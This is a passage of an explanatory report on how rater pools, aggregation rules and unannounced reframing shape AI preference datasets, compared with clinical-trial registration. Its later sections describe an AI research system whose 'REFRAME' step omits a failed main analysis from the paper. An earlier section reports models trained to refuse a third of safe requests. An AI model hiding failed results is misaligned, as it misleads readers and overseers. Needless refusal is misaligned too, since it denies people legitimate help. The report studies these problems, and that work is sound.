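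*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that demographic differences between raters had a measurable but smaller effect. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender, then tuned seven small language models on one group's ratings at a time, using equal amounts of data. Models tuned on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than those tuned on men's, scoring 0.035 lower for toxicity. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and the gap between models tuned on White and Black raters' ratings was similar.

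The choice of human raters still matters when a language model does the judging. Jha tested three language-model judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer that validates its judge against "human agreement" will therefore get a higher or lower figure depending on whom it hired.

The way Jha posed the question had far larger effects. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed a judge's verdict on 24 to 45 per cent of items. In another test, on 500 items, Jha changed only the reply format, from a short structured record to a bare digit, and one judge then agreed with its earlier verdicts just 47.2 per cent of the time. Few developers would think of the reply format as a decision about values, but a plan that omitted it would leave unspecified a choice that can change many verdicts.

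### What to do with split votes

Each pool had two raters, so Jha needed a rule for the many items on which they disagreed. One rater might choose A, for example, while the other called it a tie. The main analysis leaves these items out, but Jha also tried four rules on the full dataset.

| Rule when two raters in a pool disagree | Pools give different verdicts | Pools name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
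|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Take A if either chose it, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Take B if either chose it, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Take A if either chose it, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

Depending on the rule, the same ratings show experts and crowdworkers naming opposite winners on 2.5 per cent of items or on 29.8 per cent. Most papers would mention such a rule in an appendix, if at all. Jha dismisses the last row as an artefact, because raters in this dataset chose answer B far more often than answer A, and a rule that favours A interacts badly with that imbalance. Jha is probably right, but the developer of a new dataset would not know about the imbalance until the ratings came in, and the rule looks no stranger than the others.

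Ali and colleagues prepared their toxicity ratings in five ways, tuned the same seven models on each version, and measured how far toxicity fell compared with the untuned models. Keeping every individual rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, and averaging the ratings for each answer lowered it by 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with majority vote, 0.146 with only the first rater's judgment, and 0.039 with only the answers on which all raters agreed.

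The gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the gap between training on women's ratings and men's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the amount of data may explain some of the gap. Keeping every rating supplies about three times as many examples as keeping one per answer, and requiring unanimity would have left only roughly 15 per cent of the answers. Ali and colleagues say that they equalised the data when comparing demographic groups, but do not say that they did so when comparing aggregation rules. Averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did nearly as well as keeping them all, which suggests that quantity is not the whole explanation.

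A developer can't say which of these rules is best without first declaring a target. Ali and colleagues show convincingly that the choice of rule changes the tuned model, but they judged the rules by how much toxicity fell, as scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. That is a reasonable test if the target is a less toxic chatbot, but if the target is to reflect the raters' views, a rule that cuts toxicity further than most of them wanted would be worse.

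Other evidence suggests that the rule sometimes matters less than expected. The arithmetic for five votes at the start implied that keeping the split would teach a reward model which pairs are contested. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diverging Preferences* by training one set of reward models on majority labels and another on every rater's label, using MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. Raters clearly disagreed on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, mostly over taste, such as length and formatting, or because the request was ambiguous. Training on every label made the MultiPref model less confident, and its average predicted probability for the better answer on agreed pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.67. But it was about as confident on pairs that had divided the raters as on pairs that had not. The reward model could reliably distinguish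 the two kinds only after Zhang and colleagues changed it to predict a range of scores for each answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar remedy for the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained a reward model to output a spread of possible scores for each answer, then ranked answers by the low end of the spread, which penalises answers that some raters would have hated. In their best version, the harmful answer ranked higher in 13.4 per cent of jailbreak pairs, down from 25.1 per cent under the standard method, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The comparisons and raters were the same, so the whole difference comes from how the developer combined them.

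### A confidence filter in Anthropic's research-taste data

Filters can change the result even when all the raters are experts, as a recent Anthropic project shows. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each set of three proposals, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked a preference by comparing it with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

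The two sides agreed 53 per cent of the time before any discussion, hardly better than chance. They agreed 68 per cent of the time on judgments that researchers made after discussion and with "strong" confidence.

This comparison changes both discussion and confidence level, and the separate figures are less encouraging. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 49 per cent after discussion, slightly lower than before it. With strong confidence but no discussion, agreement was 59 per cent. With both, it was 68 per cent, but that figure is based on 65 comparisons, so the margin of error is at least 11 points either way.

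Baig and colleagues recorded their confidence as they scored, so they must have expected to use it somehow. But their account of building the benchmark doesn't say that they decided to keep only "strong" judgments, or to require that the two scores differ by at least two points, before they saw how well the judgments agreed. They say that the agreement figures validate these choices, but they calculated those figures from the same ratings that they were filtering.

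The benchmark paper helpfully reports the agreement rate for all 24 combinations of confidence, discussion, score gap and type of pair. The benchmark uses the combination with the highest agreement for each type of pair, so its figures are probably somewhat too high, as the best result from twenty pipelines would be. The filter was still a reasonable choice. Anyone might have predicted that confident judgments with a wide score gap would show higher agreement, and recording that prediction beforehand would have taken little effort.

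One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that passed the filter, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances, which it calls "a judgment call", and kept 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the labels on about 77 per cent of them. When the team made some of the removals at random instead, agreement ranged from 70 to 82 per cent, with a median of 77, so its own choice of pairs gave a typical result.

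The filter also changed whose taste the benchmark represents. Ten researchers took part, but only six supplied any of the final labels, and two of them supplied 65 of the 92. Some people report strong confidence more often than others. Baig and colleagues disclose this distribution, and researchers outside the pair that produced a label still helped to check it. Even so, a model that does well on this benchmark has matched a few confident researchers and may not match experienced researchers in general.

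### Rankings and reward models

Disagreement over individual items can disappear when the labels are added up. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref separately by the experts' labels and by the crowdworkers', and the order was identical because opposite verdicts had largely cancelled out. The same happened with the six models in MT-Bench.

Jha's plan, written in advance, was to report that the pool made no difference, and not to add models in search of a change, if the correlation between the two rankings and the lower end of its confidence interval were both above 0.9. The correlation was 1, but the lower end of the interval for MultiPref was 0.867, so strictly the condition was not met. Readers can spot this only because the paper states the rule. They cannot yet check when Jha wrote it, because the plan is not public, though Jha promises to release it after the paper is accepted.

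The ranking also stayed stable partly by luck. Changing the pool typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, and two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates a 38 per cent chance that those two would swap places. For evenly spaced models, Jha estimates that the chance of changing at least one model's rank is 28 per cent with six models, 86 per cent with ten and more than 99.9 per cent with 20.

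These estimates are rougher than they look. Jha trusts them because resampling the real data also gave 28 per cent for six models. But the formula assumes gaps of 4 points between neighbours, and the real gaps ranged from 0.8 to 11.1. If one pair alone has a 38 per cent chance of swapping, the chance that the ranking changes cannot be as low as 28 per cent, so the two methods must be measuring different things. The general conclusion still holds, because a crowded ranking has more close pairs. But it is a modest conclusion, because two neighbours trading places in a list of 50 would count as a change, and hardly anyone would care unless they were at the top.

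Training a reward model is different because every label affects the scores. Jha expects disagreement between pools to carry over into reward models but tested only judges. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas to suit a particular researcher's taste, provides some evidence. It compares reward models built from the same base model, each trained on the ratings of one person or one AI system and then tested on everyone else's. A model trained on one human researcher's ratings predicted that researcher's choices 80 per cent of the time, and a model trained on the other human's ratings predicted them 75 per cent of the time. A model trained on ratings from Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, predicted them only 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, but predicted the choices of Gemini, a Google model, 91 per cent of the time. Two people are far too few to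 represent humans in general, but the drop is large. A developer that trained its reward model on AI ratings here and tested it only against other AI ratings would have concluded that it worked.

The evidence is less clear on how much these choices affect the finished chatbot. Ali and colleagues found differences in the text their tuned models wrote. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on human choices ranked the 21 principles in roughly the same order as the raters. But when they used those reward models to tune two language models and had the language models choose between answers, the models' priorities were no closer to the raters' than before tuning. This is weak evidence that the choices lose their effect in the finished chatbot, because the models were small and the answers a model prefers may not match what it writes. Still, it suggests that a developer should test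 the tuned model as well as the reward model before claiming that either reflects its raters.

A claim that one model beats another by ten points would probably still hold with different raters, but a claim that a reward model has learned what experts prefer might not. The second claim means little unless the developer also says which experts it used, what it asked them and what it did when they disagreed.

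## Whether stated purposes change after the results are in

The developer who collects public preferences and then releases them as a policy dataset is an invented example. No published study appears to have counted how often real developers do this, although researchers have counted several related practices.

The invented survey of British adults shows how these practices differ. Suppose its reward model fails overall but predicts older people's choices well. If the developer did not expect this but writes that it did, it is HARKing. If it trains twenty reward models and reports only the best, its claim stays the same but readers never see the other nineteen results. If another team uses the ratings to compare two training algorithms, the data have a new purpose. If someone replaces the vote shares with majority labels a year after release, the labels have changed but the purpose may not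 have. New purposes and new labels are post hoc reframing only if someone presents them as the original plan.

### Warnings based on examples

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) is the best-known early complaint about such habits. It describes papers that present speculation as explanation, fail to identify what produced a gain, use mathematics to impress, or misuse words. None of these practices is quite HARKing, though some come close. The inventors of batch normalization, a common technique for training neural networks, attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", which they never defined precisely. Other researchers repeated the explanation as fact, although some later work suggests that it is wrong.

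Lipton and Steinhardt also warn that researchers can hide a lack of progress by redefining an unsolved task as an easier one. "Reading comprehension," once a grand challenge for AI, came to mean accuracy on particular datasets. The whole field changed this target gradually, and no single team was covering up a bad result.

They did not count how often the habits occur, and they say they are speculating when they suggest the habits are spreading. They drew their examples mainly from their own papers and those of established researchers, to avoid singling out students, so the examples show that the habits exist but not how common they are.

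Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, apply Kerr's term HARKing to deep learning. They describe "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. Students adjust a model by trial and error until it slightly beats the best published score, and then somebody works out an explanation. Strictly, this is HARKing only if the paper presents the explanation as the reason for trying the change. Gencoglu and colleagues present their account as a discussion among insiders and don't estimate how many papers it fits.

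Gencoglu and colleagues cite a study by Recht and colleagues, who built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and found that existing models were 4 to 15 per cent less accurate on it than on the old one. Gencoglu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that researchers had been tuning their models to the old test set. That may be right, though they mention that a similar drop on another image collection seemed to come from slightly harder images. Either way, the drop doesn't measure HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), because a team can tune too closely to a test set without changing its hypothesis.

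In *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that most experiments in the field are exploratory but that researchers present them as confirmatory. Researchers typically try many variants of a new method, then run significance tests comparing the final version with its rivals as though they had planned the comparison in advance. Herrmann and colleagues think the earlier trial and error largely invalidates those tests, and they attribute the problem to a general lack of awareness rather than dishonesty.

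Herrmann and colleagues cite other people's failed replications and comparisons. One team found that a well-tuned version of an old language model design beat newer ones, and a review of clinical prediction found no advantage for machine learning over logistic regression, a much older statistical method. A study of methods for predicting survival times found that almost any method could reach almost any rank, depending on the datasets, the measure of success and how the researchers combined the results. Researchers therefore have a lot of room to choose a flattering comparison, but the study doesn't show how many do so. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that some published work in the field has no scientific significance, though how much is unknown.

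The survey of 115 biostatistics articles described earlier comes closer to counting such changes, but it mostly found that articles leave their hypotheses unstated. If a researcher never wrote down the original hypothesis, nobody can show that the researcher later changed it. Lange and colleagues therefore value registration partly as a way to measure HARKing.

### Counting private models

Selective reporting is easier to count, because unpublished attempts sometimes leave traces. *The Leaderboard Illusion* looked for them on Chatbot Arena by scraping about 5,800 contests between models from January to March 2025, recording which models took part and how they identified themselves. It found 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images raised Meta's total to 43. The true totals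 may be higher, because the search left out other specialised leaderboards.

The same researchers entered two versions of one of their own larger models, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. This gap is harder to interpret than the one between the identical copies described earlier, because one version may have been better. The margins of error overlap, however, so luck may explain much of the gap. Choosing the better of two candidates is an ordinary part of building a product, and it misleads readers only if they take the winning score as an unbiased measurement.

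The study is also limited because the researchers never saw the scores of Meta's private models. They could count the models Meta could choose from, but they could not measure how much Meta gained by choosing among them. Another limit is that several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Cohere submitted four private models for the experiments. The researchers disclose both facts.

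Meta benefited from testing 27 private models without changing its stated purpose, because they were all meant to win users' votes. The remedy is therefore different from the one for a changed purpose, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that the site permanently publish every score and limit how many private models a company can test at once, for example to three.

### Missing descriptions and second-hand labels

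Two audits led by Stuart Geiger counted how often papers report where their labels came from. One, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020), examined 164 papers, nearly all of which trained classifiers on Twitter data. Of the 74 with newly collected human labels, 18 (24 per cent) did not report who did the labeling, and 35 (47 per cent) gave no information about the labeling instructions.

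The follow-up, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), randomly sampled 200 papers published between 2013 and 2018 in the life, physical and social sciences. Only 45 involved new human labels, and 19 of those (42 per cent) did not say who the labelers were. With so few papers, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

In both audits, several students read each paper independently and then settled their disagreements in discussion with the team leader. The students in the second audit initially all agreed on who had done the labeling in only 43.5 per cent of papers. They disagreed mostly because some had missed a passage that others had found.

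The audits, like Kunilovskaya and colleagues' larger and more recent one, measure whether descriptions are missing, not whether they have changed. A missing description does make a change harder to detect.

In the second audit, about two-thirds of the 103 papers that relied on human judgments used labels that other people had collected. Fifty-eight used only these labels, and another nine combined them with new ones. Geiger and colleagues assume that such papers have less to explain because readers can look up the original source. That is reasonable if the source describes the labels well, but the audits suggest that it often doesn't.

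Another way to look for changed purposes is to compare successive versions of papers. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) matched computer science preprints posted between 2008 and 2017 with their published versions and found that 65.7 per cent were published under the same title and 11.4 per cent under a different one. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) applied five similarity measures to papers from many fields and found very little difference, even between the first preprint and the published article.

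These results are weak evidence about whether stated purposes changed. A developer can recast a dataset of public preferences as a policy dataset by changing a few words in the abstract, which would barely affect a similarity score. A new title may just be a shorter version of the old one, with the same purpose. Most first preprints already contain results, so a purpose could have changed before any version was public.

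### Anthropic's comparisons in other people's papers

Tracing individual datasets gives a better idea of whether their stated purposes change. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are a good place to start because they are widely used. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 1,000 citations of the original paper and more than 200 models trained on the data.

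Chehbouni and colleagues examined 100 of the papers citing Bai and colleagues, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking, and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to test methods of optimising models for human preferences, or cited the work as background. Chehbouni and colleagues find this odd for a dataset meant to make models safer, but it is less odd given that Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method and left their workers to decide what "harmless" meant. Using the data to test another training method is fairly close to the original purpose, while treating the workers' choices as a standard of harmlessness departs further from it.

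Chehbouni and colleagues show how poorly the data suit that second use. They read about 4,200 conversations that workers had chosen as the less harmful of two. The model refused for safety reasons or helpfully explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8 per cent of them. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model failed to give a useful answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful, and the workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse. Only one researcher read each conversation, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The labels record which reply was less harmful, but many people seem to have read them as marking harmless replies.

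That misreading can affect a finished model. Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, an old and fairly small model, on the helpfulness comparisons alone and then on the full dataset. The full dataset raised its refusal rate from 0.08 to 61.24 per cent on unsafe requests, but also from 0.10 to 33.74 per cent on safe ones. Two other models showed the same pattern.

A claim about the data also changed as other researchers repeated it, without any one team hiding a failed result. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, the original paper mentioned a possible trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a limitation of the dataset. Half of the 100 later papers mention the trade-off, and researchers have come to treat it as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe, regardless of the data.

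### UltraFeedback and its several sets of labels

For *UltraFeedback*, another popular dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, provided all the ratings. It scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate step, it gave each answer a written critique and one overall score.

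The first version of *UltraFeedback* had "High-quality Feedback" in its title, and its abstract began with the shortage of data on human preferences. The 2024 conference version changed the phrase to "Scaled AI Feedback" and argued for going beyond human raters. A study that counted title changes would include this one, but the new title describes the source of the ratings more clearly than the old one. Nothing in the two versions suggests that a disappointing result prompted the change.

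Cui and colleagues tested their reward models on four sets of human judgments, including Anthropic's helpfulness data, and described this as a test of how well the models align with human preference. About 20 contractors had supplied most of Anthropic's data. The paper names the dataset, so the reuse is open, but it treats a record of what those contractors found helpful as evidence of human preference in general, which is a much broader target.

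Cui and colleagues also trained one reward model on the average of the four separate scores and another on the overall score, adding the same human data to both. Averaged across the four tests, the model trained on separate scores was right 71.0 per cent of the time and the other 69.9 per cent. About three-quarters of the difference came from a single test, on which the models scored 65.2 and 62.0 per cent. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate scores may be more precise, or that GPT-4 may have been more consistent because it gave the separate scores to all four answers at once. Yet two sentences later they write that the advantages "demonstrate the high quality" of the separate scores. Lipton and Steinhardt criticised this kind of shift from speculation to explanation. It isn't HARKing, since Cui and colleagues don't claim to have predicted the result.

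Later users have derived different labels from the same material. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the version that Tunstall and colleagues made for their chatbot Zephyr. That version pairs the answer GPT-4 scored highest with one of the other three, picked at random. The paper also notes that a model trained on these pairs learns from stronger models, not directly from human feedback. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) specifies that the winner was the answer with the highest overall score. For its own experiments, it replaced those labels with choices made by another model, PairRM, so that the same judge would label both the old data and the new.

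*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) instead averages the four separate scores and uses only the 19,579 prompts tagged with the helpfulness principle. *MAPES* (2026) sorts the Zephyr pairs into four groups, one for each quality, according to which score most favours the winning answer.

An invented pair of answers shows how much this can matter.

| | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
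|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 |
| Answer B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 |

Answer B has the higher average score, but answer A scores higher on helpfulness. If the overall score favours B, *MAPES* treats the pair as an example of honesty, because honesty and truthfulness tie for the largest gap and its fixed order puts honesty first. If the overall score favours A, *MAPES* treats the same pair as an example of helpfulness. PairRM might choose either answer.

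All of these papers say what they did, so this is open relabeling. A maintainer who corrected an error in the scores and posted the new file with a dated note would also be relabeling openly, and would improve the data. But readers can no longer tell from the name "UltraFeedback" which labels a model was trained on. Even a careful description can leave doubt. The appendix to *MAPES* describes its filtering twice, giving the number of remaining pairs as about 36,000 in one place and 43,080 in the other, before a further step reduces them to 21,828. And a developer who tried every set of labels and reported only the best run would be choosing labels by their results, even though each set is public and defensible.

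### Changing a plan with and without telling readers

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study outside preference data, shows how open change differs from silent reframing. It lists every amendment to its plan, with the date and the evidence the researchers already had. They advise sceptical readers to look at the evidence first.

In Amendment 13, for example, the researchers disclosed that they had run only 12 of the 23 model versions they had registered, and that they would add three more under a rule fixed in advance. They recorded this amendment after one of their main tests had found no effect. Readers may reasonably suspect that the result influenced the decision, and they have the information to judge for themselves. Amendment 14 replaces one method of calculating margins of error with another that requires less computation. It is less worrying because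 the researchers filed it before analysing the enlarged set of models.

*OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that does research and writes it up. Its instructions include a final step headed "REFRAME", in which the system picks the strongest supported analysis to lead its paper. The system records any weak or failed analysis, including a failed main analysis, in its log, and "the paper does not mention it".

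The designers added some protection and describe the rule as a guard against HARKing. The system must count every statistical test it ran and correct for that number. The leading result must survive the correction and show a clear effect. If nothing qualifies, the system must report a mixed or null result. These precautions should prevent many false findings, but if a study is silently reframed, readers of the paper still would not learn that it had set out to test something else and failed.

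The instructions show what the designers wanted, but not how often the system does it. Unlike most human research teams, the system logs what it tries, so anyone with enough logs and finished papers could count how often a failed main analysis was left out of the paper.

### A study that could count reframing

A similar comparison for alignment datasets would need a record of the dataset's purpose written before the developer saw any results. Ethics applications, funding proposals, contracts with rating firms, the raters' instructions and the earliest files in a project's code repository could supply one. Researchers would compare these with every later version of the paper, the data card (the description posted with the dataset) and the release announcement.

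Researchers would have to choose the datasets before reading about them, perhaps by taking every preference dataset released in a given year with more than a set number of downloads. Choosing suspicious cases would repeat the weakness of the early warnings. Readers who did not know which document came first would then record the target, rater pool and aggregation rule described in each document. A separate group would judge whether the targets conflicted, whether the developer had seen results before the change, and whether any public document mentioned the change. A dataset would count as reframed only if its own developer had changed the target after seeing results without saying so. The researchers would count reuse by other teams and changes to the labels alone separately.

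If ten out of 100 datasets met that definition, the true rate would probably lie between about 6 and 17 per cent. Even if none did, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 per cent. Datasets without early records would need their own category, because otherwise the developers who kept the worst records would look the most honest. The readers would also need practice and time to discuss hard cases. Geiger's students often disagreed at first about who had labeled the data, and deciding what the labels were meant to represent is harder.

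Many developers would refuse to hand over contracts and internal proposals, and those with something to hide would have the most reason to refuse. A study could instead recruit developers at the start of their projects and ask each to leave a sealed page with an independent group, stating the target, the pool and the rule. Developers could later change all three and would not have to publish the page. After two years, the group would compare the pages with the released datasets. Writing the page might make some developers stick to their original purpose, so the study would probably underestimate how often developers outside it change theirs.

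## What registration did in clinical trials

Medical researchers have compared the early records of clinical trials with the published results. They can do so because journals, and then governments, made registration compulsory. Nobody has yet compared the early records of many alignment datasets with what their developers released.

### How registration became compulsory

A 1997 law created the US public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, but registration remained largely voluntary, and by 2004 registries held only a small proportion of trials. That September, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced a registration requirement in *Clinical Trial Registration*. Its eleven member journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered it by the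 time enrolment began. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

The editors wanted a public record of every trial because researchers and sponsors are least likely to publish trials that fail, are inconclusive or threaten someone's income. They expected companies to object that registration would reveal their plans to rivals, and argued that greater public confidence would make up for this. They offered no evidence for that claim, but companies that wanted to publish in the leading journals had little choice but to register their trials.

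The rule exempted early trials of toxicity. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) conceded in a follow-up statement, *Update on Trials Registration*, that compulsory registration might also slow exploratory trials, such as those investigating the biology of a disease. For the next two years, each editor would decide whether to consider an unregistered trial of this kind, and its authors would have to show that they had a sound reason for not registering. Critics of preregistering datasets have the same worry about exploratory work, and the editors' answer would suit them fairly well.

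The US Congress followed with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which required sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them and to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until the government published a detailed rule in 2016. Since 2008, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research on people, has required researchers to register every trial before recruiting the first participant.

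### What an entry must contain

De Angelis and colleagues adopted a list of 20 items that advisers to the World Health Organization had drawn up. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* gives the current number as 24. Many are administrative, such as sponsors and contact details. The items most useful for checking a finished paper are the treatments compared, who may take part, how many people the researchers plan to enrol, and the primary and key secondary outcomes, each with its time of measurement. The primary outcome is the one that matters most to patients, doctors and others with a stake in the trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* adds that researchers should also use it to calculate how many participants they need.

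Some companies had already registered trials without disclosing much, by entering "investigational drug" where the form asked for the drug's name. De Angelis and colleagues announced that they would treat such entries as incomplete. A developer could just as easily enter "human preferences" as the target of a dataset, so someone would have to read the entries and reject the uninformative ones.

Even a meaningful entry could leave the analysis unspecified, because none of the 20 items covers it. De Angelis and colleagues give "blood pressure at 12 months" as an example of a primary outcome. It could mean the average pressure, the average fall since the trial began or the share of patients below some threshold, and a researcher could calculate all three before choosing one.

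Newer guidelines call for more detail. CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, and SPIRIT is its companion for protocols, the full plans researchers write beforehand. The same group updated both in 2025. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to specify for each outcome what they measured, when they measured it, how they expressed it for analysis and the "method of aggregation", such as a median or a proportion. They also ask researchers to state where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan.

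### Estimands

Researchers can specify all of this and still leave the meaning of their result unclear. In 2019 the international body that harmonises drug rules published ICH E9(R1), an addendum to its guideline on trial statistics. Under the addendum, researchers should define their estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, by stating the treatments they are comparing, the population, the outcome measured for each person, and the summary measure used to compare the groups. They should also state how they will handle events after treatment starts that change what the measurement means, such as a patient switching drugs.

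Suppose 100 patients take a new painkiller and another 100 take a placebo. After 12 weeks, 60 patients on the drug and 50 on the placebo are free of severe pain, but 15 of the 60 and 30 of the 50 also needed a second painkiller. If the researchers ignore the second painkiller, the drug helps 10 more patients per hundred than the placebo. If they count everyone who needed it as a failure, the successes fall to 45 and 20, and the difference rises to 25. The first comparison measures the drug's benefit alongside ordinary care, and the second measures how much more often the drug is enough by itself than the placebo is. Both are legitimate, but researchers who chose between them after seeing the data could more than double the reported benefit without changing the registered outcome.

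The invented survey of British adults shows how an estimand might translate to preference data.

| Part of the estimand | Painkiller trial | Survey of British adults | Nearest choice in a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments | Drug or placebo | Answer A or answer B | Target |
| Population | Adults with the condition | Adults in Great Britain | Target |
| Measure | Free of severe pain at 12 weeks | Which answer the person would rather receive | Target, through the exact question |
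| Later events | Taking a second painkiller | Quitting halfway, or letting a chatbot choose | Exclusion rules for the rater pool |
| Summary | Difference between two proportions | Share who choose A | Aggregation rule |

The rater pool is the worst fit for an estimand, because an estimand describes the people a claim is about and the pool is whoever answered. A developer could register the preferences of British adults as its estimand and then hire professional raters in another country, so it has to register the pool separately, as part of its method. Rules for excluding raters can also change the estimand unintentionally. For example, a developer that drops inconsistent raters is estimating the preferences of adults who answer consistently.

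The aggregation rule fits only in part, because developers combine the votes on each pair and then combine the pairs when they train the reward model. In the earlier example with 100 raters, 60 per cent preferred A to B, but the fitted model ranked B first. Registering "the share who prefer A" would settle only the first step.

Some datasets have no estimand. If raters have authority in Coyne's sense, their vote is the decision, not an estimate of something else. The developer can still register the voting rule before voting begins.

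### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) analyses 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded since 1970. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

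In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to make that the primary outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate. This suggests that researchers before 2000 may often have picked their outcomes after seeing the results.

This does not prove that registration caused the decline. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that researchers used placebos about as often in both periods, which makes tougher comparisons an unlikely explanation. But they accept that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves new treatments less room to help, and that the institute had taken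 a larger part in designing the trials. They state that their study cannot show what caused the decline.

More of the early trials used outcomes such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than the death rate. This doesn't explain the decline, because success also fell among trials whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a stroke or heart attack. Going by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, roughly 7 of 14 such trials succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

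The timing of registration is a bigger weakness. Kaplan and Irvin checked that researchers had registered before publication, not before collecting data. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them had probably enrolled patients before anyone could register them there. The study gives good reason to distrust the earlier successes, but we can't tell from it how much of the decline registration caused.

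### Sixty-seven trials and fifty-eight letters

Researchers switch outcomes when they drop a registered outcome, add a new one, swap a primary outcome with a secondary one or change the time of measurement. A registered plan exposes the switch only if someone compares the plan with the paper.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared planned and reported outcomes for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked for a plan dated before each trial began, using the protocol if it was public and the registry entry if not. One researcher compared the plan with the paper, a second checked the comparison and a senior colleague repeated it. If a paper disclosed a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported. They wrote to the journal about every trial with an undisclosed discrepancy.

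| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

Of the trials, 58 (87 per cent) needed a letter. One undisclosed change to a minor outcome was enough to require one, so that figure overstates the damage. The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of primary outcomes but only 55 per cent of secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without saying so. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any change misled doctors. They cite an earlier review of 27 similar studies, eight of which examined whether switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results. It did in half the trials.

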